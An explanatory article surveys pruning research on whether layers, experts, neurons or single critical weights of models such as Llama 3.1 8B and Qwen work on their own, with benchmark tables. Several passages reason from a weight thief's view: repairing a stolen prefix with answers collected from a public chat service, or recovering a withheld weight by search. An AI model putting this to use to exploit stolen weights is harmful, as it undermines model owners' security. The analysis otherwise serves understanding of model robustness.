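# Whether parts or partial copies of a trained AI model can work on their own

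## What a trained model consists of, and what it means for a part to work

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code that runs them. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and afterwards they determine what the model outputs for any given input. Because weights are stored in ordinary files, people can copy, delete, publish or steal some of them and leave the rest. How useful such a part is depends on what it did in the full model and what its holder wants to use it for.

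### From input to output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector by looking up the token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. In the smallest model of Llama 3.1, a family of openly released models from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers.

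The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and brings in a mix of their vectors, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The running code turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

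Each block adds its result to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and layers affect one another only through it.

Elhage and colleagues also analyze a transformer with no layers, only an embedding matrix and an output matrix. It runs, but it can't move information from one position to another, so the best it can do is predict which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

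### Why some layers can go and others cannot

The addition is what makes layers removable. In a network with a residual stream, each layer computes:

new stream = old stream + layer(old stream)

If a network adds each layer's output to a running stream, deleting a layer leaves the stream as it was before that layer, with all the earlier results still in it. Without this addition, the network passes forward only the layer's output, so deleting the layer breaks the only route from input to output.

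Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared image-recognition networks with and without skip connections. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance, while most single-block deletions barely affected a residual network with 54 blocks. They attribute this to the number of paths through a residual network. A signal can go through each block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them.

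Counting paths treats all blocks alike, but language models depend on some blocks more than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, got the same result on two model families and concluded that the first layer is really an extension of the embedding. Without that layer, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a similar collapse in two much larger models of 80 layers each.

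In some models the reason is more specific. In Llama 3 8B, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the first layer's feed-forward block writes an enormous value into the stream at the marker that opens the text, and attention heads in later layers then concentrate on that position. Zeroing the block's contribution there removed the pattern at every depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that such values appear abruptly in a single layer rather than building up gradually. So a model can often work without a layer that refines a running sum, but not without the one layer that supplies a signal all the later ones use.

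Models tolerate changes to their middle layers best, but only within limits. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that these layers share a common representation but are not redundant. In *No Free Swap* (2026), the damage grew faster than the number of layers removed, because each deletion also disturbs the input to the remaining layers.

### Detachable pieces and files

A mixture-of-experts model has, in many of its layers, a set of feed-forward blocks called experts instead of a single block. A small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. Each expert is only part of one layer and has no embedding, attention or output matrix. DeepSeek-V3 uses experts in most of its layers, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes.

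An encoder turns an image or a sound into vectors that a language model can process alongside its token vectors. Developers can train the encoder separately and attach it to a language model afterwards.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a larger base model, so it can't work without that model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained an adapter with 2.1 million weights, 0.16% of the size of its base model, OLMo-1B. It raised the model's score on school science questions from 60.7% to 66.9%.

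A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, and a long training run usually leaves many. To store a large checkpoint, engineers divide it by file size into files called shards, so a shard need not match any function of the model. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* lists four shards, of 4.6, 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 gigabytes, plus a small index.

### Where the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are

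Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, gives 32 layers, a stream 4,096 numbers wide and a feed-forward width of 14,336. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the remaining settings, including 32 attention heads that share eight sets of keys and values, and a vocabulary of 128,256.

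In each layer, the attention block has two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024, and the feed-forward block has three of 4,096 × 14,336. The embedding and output matrices are separate, each 128,256 × 4,096. Each layer also has a few thousand scaling weights, too few to visibly change the parameter count.

| Part | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block, one layer | 42 million | 0.5% |
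| Feed-forward block, one layer | 176 million | 2.2% |
| One whole layer | 218 million | 2.7% |
| All 32 layers | 6.98 billion | 86.9% |
| Embedding and output matrices | 1.05 billion | 13.1% |
| Whole model | 8.03 billion | 100% |

These shares are a very poor guide to ability. The embedding and output matrices make up 13% of the weights, but on their own they could at best predict the next word from the current one. Each layer makes up 2.7%. The first is indispensable, but *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that 21 of 31 layers tested in the older Llama 2 7B could be removed individually with only slight harm.

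In the most lopsided case, Subramanian and colleagues set three weights to zero in Llama 3 8B, which has the same layer dimensions, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, dropped from 80.8% to 25.1%. At two bytes per weight, they changed six bytes out of about 16 billion. Earlier researchers had located these weights by the huge values they produce in the stream. Size alone does not reliably identify such weights, since zeroing the largest candidates in five other models, including the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had no measurable effect. The rest of the model needed the three weights to run properly, but they did not store the lost ability, so a thief who took only those three would have nothing usable.

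How well part of a model works can depend on the test and on a single attention head. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B until about 4 billion weights remained. This half-model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects with four options per question, against 67% for the full model. On six tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, it averaged 39%, against 69% for the full model. When they then disabled one attention head, the half-model's MMLU score fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Based on the dimensions above, the weights belonging to that head alone make up roughly 0.013% of the full model.

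### Three questions about a part

A part *works alone* if it produces useful output with only ordinary running code around it. It *works in a host* if it does its job when attached to another model. It *helps rebuild* if it lowers the data, computation or queries needed to recreate the whole model. The same part often meets one of these definitions but not another. For example, an adapter is useless alone but fully effective in its host, and a broken stack of layers may still reduce the training needed to rebuild the model by a good deal.

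**Works alone.** The quickest test is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of *n* tokens, where the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. Llama 3 8B scores 7.44 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, which makes it about as uncertain as an even choice among seven or eight tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would score 128,256. *Language Models* (2023) explains that perplexity depends heavily on the test text, so a comparison between a part and the full model needs to use the same text for both.

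Perplexity can understate the damage to a model because the test always supplies the true preceding text. In use, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. In *CompressionBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that compress other models, pruned models (those with some weights removed after training) sometimes repeated themselves or stopped early when they had to write whole programs. Token-by-token scores can miss this failure. They can also miss the loss of factual knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

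Benchmark scores need two comparisons, one with the full model and one with chance. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and 50% on a test with two, and *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) lists common benchmarks of both sorts. With its three weights zeroed, Llama 3 8B went from 73.9% to 48.2% on WinoGrande, a two-option test. That is 65% of the original score, and it is also slightly worse than tossing a coin. A fairer figure for what survives is

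(part − chance) / (full model − chance)

which here comes out just below zero. The half-model of Bick and colleagues looks different in this light too. Guessing would average about 33% on their six knowledge tests, so a score of 39% is close to nothing.

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that the model usually doesn't have to write an answer. The testing program computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and picks the highest. A damaged model therefore only has to rank the right answer above three others, whereas to write the answer itself, it would have to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, several times in a row.

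Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured the difference between choosing the right answer from a list and writing it. They set half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, to zero and looked at questions that the original had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", though it still chose the right option. The second answer is vague rather than false, so strict marking may account for some of the gap. When the researchers drew ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. The pruned model thus kept most of the knowledge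 but was less likely to produce it in a single answer. Multiple choice overstates what such a part can do as it stands, while a single written answer understates what someone could get from it by drawing several.

The gap can be much wider. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 and it could no longer write coherent text, yet it still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test. Retraining doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a pruned and retrained Llama model kept nearly 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63% of its performance on tasks that require written answers.

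To test whether a part **works in a host**, researchers run the host with and without it. Bick and colleagues trained the layers of a model with a different architecture, one by one, to imitate those of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model scored 33% on MMLU. They then swapped in original Llama layers one at a time, with no further training. Most swaps had no effect or lowered the score, but the layer containing the critical head raised it to 50%, and that head alone raised it to 44%. This host was unusually well suited to Llama's parts because its own layers were trained to produce the same vectors as Llama's, which would not be true of an arbitrary model.

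**The part helps rebuild a model.** This is tested by comparing recovery training, which repairs a model after parts are removed, with the training needed to build a model of the same size from scratch. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B design on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They then trained models of the reduced design from random weights, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

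| What they removed | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of the 32 layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Half the individual weights, spread over all layers | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

For someone who obtained the part without paying for the original training, the 50-billion comparison is the relevant one, and the part does better in both cases. The last column gives a rough idea of how much training each part can replace. A fresh model trained on 200 billion extra tokens overtook the sixteen intact layers but not the scattered half. The advantage shrinks as more weights are removed. With about 81% of them gone (leaving two of 32 layers in the layer-removal case), starting from the remaining part was no better than starting from scratch.

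## Removing layers from Llama and Qwen models

Much of the research on shortened language models builds on *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), in which Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed more and more layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. They gave each shortened model a little extra training to help it recover. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Alibaba's early Qwen models.

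The researchers saw two possible explanations. Either training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the early layers hold most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. The half-model that Bick and colleagues built kept its MMLU score while losing most other knowledge, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

The 2024 paper also contains signs that the removed layers had a function. After recovery training, the error in predicting ordinary web text grew steadily from the first removal. Scores also fell from the first removal on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model answers in writing, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue. However, when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, their scores again stayed flat at first. Gromov and colleagues concluded that having to write long answers did not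 cause the drop on GSM8K, and that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recall.

### How researchers choose layers and repair the cut

Removing a block of layers should do the least damage where the block changes the residual stream least. To measure the change, Gromov and colleagues compare the vector *a* that enters a block with the vector *b* that leaves it, at the last token of a sample text:

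distance = (1/π) · arccos( a·b / (|a| |b|) )

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. To remove *n* layers, the researchers average this distance over many texts for every run of *n* consecutive layers. They delete the run with the smallest average and connect its input directly to the next remaining layer. That layer then receives a vector close to the one it would have received without the deletion. The smallest distances are mostly among the later layers, but the final layer changes the stream a great deal, and the researchers advise against removing it.

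Recovery training then adjusts the remaining layers to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues trained adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, using a single graphics processor. Xu and colleagues used more than a hundred times as much text, 50 billion tokens, to retrain their shortened Llama. The adapter training improved MMLU scores only modestly and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before the scores collapsed, but it restored most of the lost quality in text prediction.

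Most of the repair seems to happen next to the removed layers. Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which deletes layers backwards from the second-to-last without measuring anything. Its results were poor without recovery training but about as good as the distance method's with it, so a small amount of training could make up for a badly placed cut. In *The Structural Scalpel*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained only the two layers on either side of the gap. After they removed 20% of the layers from Llama 3 70B, the model kept 95% of its average score on seven multiple-choice tests. Llama 2 7B kept 91% at the same setting and 83% with 30% of its layers removed. These percentages are not corrected for guessing.

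The two blocks inside a layer also differ in how much a model depends on them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Mistral 7B in which removing eight attention blocks lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight feed-forward blocks lowered it to 53.4%. Attention blocks are also much smaller than feed-forward blocks. In their own tests on five models, Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention blocks. Accuracy often held up, but the probabilities the models assigned to their answers became a less reliable guide to how often those answers were right.

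### Mathematics, code and summaries

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much a single layer matters when a model has to write its answer. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without any repair, and gave each altered model GSM8K maths problems, HumanEval+ programming tasks and news articles to summarise. Removing some early layers from Qwen or some deeper ones from Llama made little difference. Removing certain other layers made the models much worse at maths and programming, and these critical layers differed between models and tasks. Summaries mostly held up, except when the removal made the model's output generally repetitive.

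Repetition explains only some of the damage. The models often lost a basic skill that the task required. One shortened model set up a problem about egg production correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made it much more likely to leave brackets unbalanced in its code. Near the steepest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text still read normally. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble on after a correct answer without lowering its test scores.

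The researchers tested these skills separately from writing by asking for a single token, either the answer to a short sum or a missing closing bracket. They removed seven of Qwen's 28 layers and then repaired the model by training it on the full model's answers.

| Qwen-2.5-7B | Full model | Seven layers removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, one-token answer | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Sums, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
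| Closing the right bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Lost arithmetic is still only a small part of the damage in mathematics. The researchers had an AI model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the repaired one. Reasoning errors made up about two thirds of both samples, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. But the repaired model got about 71% of all problems wrong, and the full model about 11%. Scaling the samples to those totals suggests that reasoning errors rose from roughly 7% of all problems to 47%, and pure calculation errors from under 2% to 16%.

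More training recovers only part of the lost performance. With eight layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9% on GSM8K. Retraining all its remaining weights on the full model's answers to GSM8K practice problems raised the score to 51.5% at best, against 79.3% for the full model. Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4% for the full model. In a separate test of general repair on Qwen, ten times as much training data raised its mathematics score but barely changed its average across four written tasks.

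Much more extensive retraining also failed to fully restore performance. Nvidia made the public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it some more, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Such a model can probably score higher, because Nvidia reported better results after later training in mathematics and code that the public version lacks.

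### Where the collapse begins

The sudden drop on multiple-choice tests may depend on where in the model an answer takes shape. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, read the residual stream after every layer as if that layer were the last. They passed the vector through the model's final scaling step and output matrix, which gives a score for each answer option, and calculated:

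margin = score of the correct option − highest score of any wrong option

The average margin is negative in the early layers, then turns positive at a certain depth and stays positive. The researchers call the part before this point the Silent Phase and the part after it the Decisive Phase. They then removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that changed the stream least, and measured again after each removal. The table gives the boundary between the phases in each model and the two pruning ratios at which they compared the models' answers to ARC-Easy science questions.

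| Model | Boundary | Share removed, no collapse | Share removed, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Layer 18 | 12.5% (4 layers) | 37.5% (12 layers) |
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Layer 19 | 12.5% (4 layers) | 37.5% (12 layers) |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | Layer 30 | 11.1% (4 layers) | 30.6% (11 layers) |

The researchers tested only certain ratios, so each threshold lies somewhere between the two. For the Llama models, the order of removal helps locate it. In the versions with 12 layers removed, the first 11 came from the later phase and the twelfth from the early phase. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model can safely lose much of its later phase, but that cutting into the early phase as well leaves it too short ever to favour the correct answer. Fine-tuning partly restored Llama 3 8B after 12 layers were removed, but not after 13 or 14.

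Similarity between vectors can hide this failure. When the researchers removed half the layers of Llama 3 8B, the average vectors after the last remaining layer still resembled those after layer 24 of the full model. But at the position where the model gives its answer, the vectors resembled only those after layer 9.

The evidence supports a narrow bottleneck just before the boundary between the two phases better than an early phase in which every layer is essential. Removing only layer 17 of Llama 3 8B lowered its average on seven multiple-choice tests to 68.7%, while removing only layer 19, just past the boundary, left it at 75.9%. But removing only layer 16, which is also in the early phase, left it at 74.8%. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse after losing layer 2, the fourth layer removed.

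Across models and tests, the later the boundary, the fewer layers could be removed before scores collapsed (a correlation of −0.96). This fits the low collapse point that Gromov and colleagues found for older Qwen models, but a correlation based on three models is weak evidence. The boundary is also a poor guide to performance on written work, because mathematics and code get worse long before multiple-choice scores collapse.

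### Removing neurons from every layer

A copy can also keep every layer but lack some of the neurons, meaning the intermediate values in the feed-forward blocks. Engineers remove a neuron by deleting a row from two of its block's matrices and a column from the third.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics or code. They compared each neuron's average activity on the model's own subject with its activity on general questions and conversation, then removed the neurons least specific to the subject, taking the same number from every layer. The mathematics models were scored on GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

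| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| 35%, then fine-tuning | 73.8% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 31.1% |

Siam and colleagues find that the decline becomes steeper beyond roughly 15–20% of the neurons. That range is a fair average, but the models differ a lot. The larger mathematics model still scored 82.9% with a quarter of its neurons removed, then lost another 14 points in the next step. The smaller code model lost 15 points with the first 5%. The researchers did not prune the attention blocks or the embedding, so removing 20% of the neurons removes less than 20% of the weights.

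Many of the damaged models could no longer stop writing. In the larger mathematics model, the share of answers that repeated endlessly or never ended properly rose from 0.5% to 27.5% with 20% of the neurons removed, and to 99.7% with 30% removed. The model often gave the right answer first, so a program that cuts the text off at that point could still use the answer.

Which neurons are missing matters more than how many. When the researchers instead removed the neurons most specific to the subject, the models were close to failure with about 5% of neurons removed and lost all accuracy at about 10%. A copy with 90% of the neurons could therefore be nearly intact or useless.

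### Holding only the first layers

If the copying stopped partway, a thief could have only a prefix of the model, meaning the embedding matrix and the first layers, rather than a thinned-out version of the whole model. To get text from a prefix, the thief would have to take the output early, a method called early exit. This requires the output matrix, which comes after the last layer. Some models reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix, but Llama 3.1 8B does not, so a prefix of it produces vectors but no text.

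Even with the output matrix, half a model is usually not enough to work on its own. The first half of Llama 3 8B (16 layers) ends just before the boundary that Shi and colleagues found, and the first half of Qwen3-4B (18 layers) ends far before it. Up to about layer 13 of Llama 3 8B, applying the output matrix to the residual stream gives mostly the same answer option whatever the question. This test may understate what the early layers contain, because training fitted the output matrix to the last layer's vectors. A thief could train a new matrix for an earlier layer.

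A longer prefix with some further training performs better. Shrestha and colleagues made two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one without its last eight layers and one without eight layers chosen by similarity, and trained both on the full model's answers. A thief without the full weights could collect such answers through a public chat service. The table gives the share of the original score each version kept.

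| Test | Last eight layers missing | Eight layers missing, chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 96% | 98% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 63% | 76% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 56% | 63% |
| MBPP+ (code from a description) | 25% | 39% |
| XSUM (summaries) | 3% | 75% |

The very low score for summaries depends on the repair data, since a version missing the same layers kept 64% after training on a different set of instructions. The gap in mathematics and code is more consistent, and it was wider in Qwen-2.5-7B. That model kept 15% of its GSM8K score without its last seven layers, compared with 33% when the researchers used similarity to choose which layers to remove.

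These losses may be consistent with other evidence that models underuse their later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer affects the work of all the following ones. It found that layers in the second half depend very little on each other, but that nearly every layer matters for predicting the next token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of later layers in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, though it describes its own measures as somewhat unstable. If the later layers make many small and largely independent corrections, a model can do without a few of them, but a prefix lacks them all.

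A prefix is much more useful for tasks that don't involve generating text. A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of other passages. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cut off the last layers of several language models and trained what remained as encoders. Removing 30–50% of a model did little harm, and quality fell sharply only when about a billion weights or fewer remained. The first half of an 8-billion-weight model is well above that size, so someone with only that half could build a good search tool without the output matrix.

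### The super weight

All these experiments remove millions of weights or more, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing just one weight can be enough to destroy a model's ability to write text. Deleting it made perplexity roughly a thousand times worse and reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. According to *The Super Weight*, a summary by Apple, where the researchers worked, Llama-7B has one such weight, and removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

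A single run of the model is enough to find a critical weight, and its position does not depend on the text. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, the same nine weights produced the largest values every time. Zeroing the critical weights in that model multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report a similar collapse after disabling three to ten neurons, mostly in a model's outer layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that these models depend in the same way on a few whole experts.

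It is less clear how many models have a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in the five models, but these could still have critical weights, because the researchers searched for them only by weight size.

How well a 99.9% complete copy works depends on which 0.1% of the weights is missing. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.1% is about 8 million weights. If the missing weights were spread at random, even a model with three critical weights, such as Llama 3 8B, would keep all three in 99.7% of cases, and the copy would probably work almost as well as the original. The effect is less predictable if the missing weights are all in one place. Eight million weights amount to about 14% of one feed-forward matrix, or to the embeddings of nearly 2,000 vocabulary entries. A gap that size could ruin the model if it fell in the wrong matrix, and in the embedding matrix it would leave the model unable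 to process certain words.

A copy that fails for this reason is still close to a working model. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after deleting its super weight. Training a small correction to one row of weights on an ordinary processor recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The correction compensated for the deleted weight without recreating it. Someone who knew which weight was missing could more simply try a range of values and keep the one that gave the lowest perplexity. Withholding a single weight would therefore protect a model poorly, and developers who withhold part of a model keep back whole layers.

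## Cutting experts out of mixture-of-experts models

Most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are in its experts, so a copy can include every layer and still lack half the weights. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion weights (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*). A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but all of them have to be in memory, so engineers have a strong reason to delete some. Their experiments show how well a model works with some of its experts missing.

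### How a router picks experts

The attention block of a mixture-of-experts layer works as usual. The router then multiplies the vector at each position by a small matrix, which gives one score per expert, and converts the scores into probabilities. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1. Only these *k* experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their results:

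output(x) = g₁(x)·f₁(x) + g₂(x)·f₂(x) + … + gₖ(x)·fₖ(x)

Here f is what an expert computes from the vector *x*, and g is the expert's rescaled probability, or router weight. The model adds the sum to the residual stream, as it would add the output of an ordinary feed-forward block.

Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the router gives expert A 45%, B 15% and C 10%, with the rest spread over other experts. After the top two shares are rescaled to total 100%, the output is 75% A and 25% B. If A is deleted, the router selects C in its place, and the mix becomes 60% B and 40% C. The layer still runs, but C's output has replaced A's, and B's share has risen from 25% to 60%. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) argues that the replacement causes most of the damage, because the change in B's share alters only the size of B's contribution and not its direction.

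A single expert turns one vector into another at one layer, and it can't read or write text without the model's attention blocks and its embedding and output matrices. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Jha (2026) prunes in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, for a total of 10,240. Each expert consists of three 2,048 × 512 matrices, which hold about 3.1 million weights, or 0.009% of the model. The router picks eight experts in every layer, so each token passes through 320 of them, plus one shared expert per layer that always runs. Developers also train the experts together with the rest of the model, unlike modules trained separately so that they can be detached.

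### Scoring experts for removal

Hardly any experts can be deleted on the grounds that the router never uses them, because developers usually penalize uneven use during training to keep all the experts in use. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tracked the router of a 35-billion-weight model over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and 500,000 tokens of code. No layer had more than one unused expert. The most-used half of the experts received 89% of the router weight on Wikipedia text and 81% on code, so deleting the other half would still affect a substantial part of the computation.

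Researchers therefore score experts by what they contribute. They run sample text through the full model, record what each expert does, and delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer along with the matching rows of the router's matrix. REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues, multiplies an expert's router weight by the length of its output vector:

score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖, over the tokens for which the router picked j

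The choice of tokens to average over matters because an average over all tokens would give a low score to an expert that the router rarely picks, even if that expert has a strong effect when active.

The rule used to score experts for removal can determine whether the pruned model works at all. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts, without retraining, from two very large models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights. On two sets of programming tasks, Qwen3-Coder averaged 63.6% before pruning, 61.9% after pruning with REAP, and 1.0% after they deleted the least-used experts instead. The figures for Kimi-K2 were 63.1%, 62.4% and 5.6%.

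Merging similar experts by averaging them worked worse than deleting them on tasks that require writing. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average score on programming tasks fell from 55.8% to 54.1% with REAP, which deletes experts, and to between 36% and 40% with two merging methods. After a deletion, the router can still adjust each surviving expert's share for every token, whereas merged experts become a fixed blend that it can only turn up or down as a whole.

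The REAP versions lost more on other tests. Kimi-K2's average on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and its score on multi-step tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. The reverse happened when researchers removed layers from Llama and Qwen models. Multiple-choice scores held up, while written mathematics and code deteriorated. The likely reason for the difference is that Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to remove from these two models largely by using samples of code and tool use. When they used general web text instead, coding scores collapsed, in several cases to zero.

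### What survives depends on the selection text

Jha tested this trade-off in more detail, using REAP to remove the same number of experts from every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, again without retraining. The selection text was 70% coding and 30% general material. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems.

| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
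|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half the experts removed, the model's HumanEval+ score stayed the same within the margin of error, but its MBPP+ score fell by 4.5 points, more than chance would explain. Perplexity on general chat more than doubled, even though nearly a third of the text used to select experts was general. Jha did not test the pruned model on tasks outside coding, so it is unclear how much knowledge the model lost.

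A random half of the same model scored only 31.1% on HumanEval+, even though its perplexity on code was 4.82, better than the full model's. The perplexity test did not detect the half model's errors, which built up only when it had to write a program by itself.

REAP did not do as well on Google's Gemma-4-26B. Removing half the experts with REAP lowered the model's HumanEval+ score from 92.7% to 76.2%, while choosing which experts to remove by the total router weight they received gave 89.0%. Neither rule is reliable for all models. With only a quarter of the experts left, the Gemma model pruned with REAP scored 0%, and the Qwen model pruned by total router weight could not complete the test.

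*Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers removed half the experts from Qwen1.5-MoE, an older and smaller model, and tested what remained on a wide range of subjects. They used 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K to choose which experts to remove. One of their selection rules, the Fisher score, estimates how much the model's predictions would change if an expert's weights changed slightly. They also tried keeping every expert but removing half the neurons in each.

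| Test | Full model | Half the experts, chosen by use | Half the experts, chosen by Fisher score | Half the neurons in every expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.9% | 1.9% | 18.0% | 35.0% |
| Code | 28.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Mixed reasoning | 30.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 59.8% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 49.4% |

He and colleagues conclude that whole experts are too coarse a unit to remove. Jha replies that such pruning fails when the model has to handle every kind of task, but loses almost nothing when the selection text and the test come from the same field. Jha's claim fits the table's code scores, which collapsed even with the finer method because the selection text was mathematics. It does not fully fit the mathematics scores, which still fell by half or more although the selection text and test matched.

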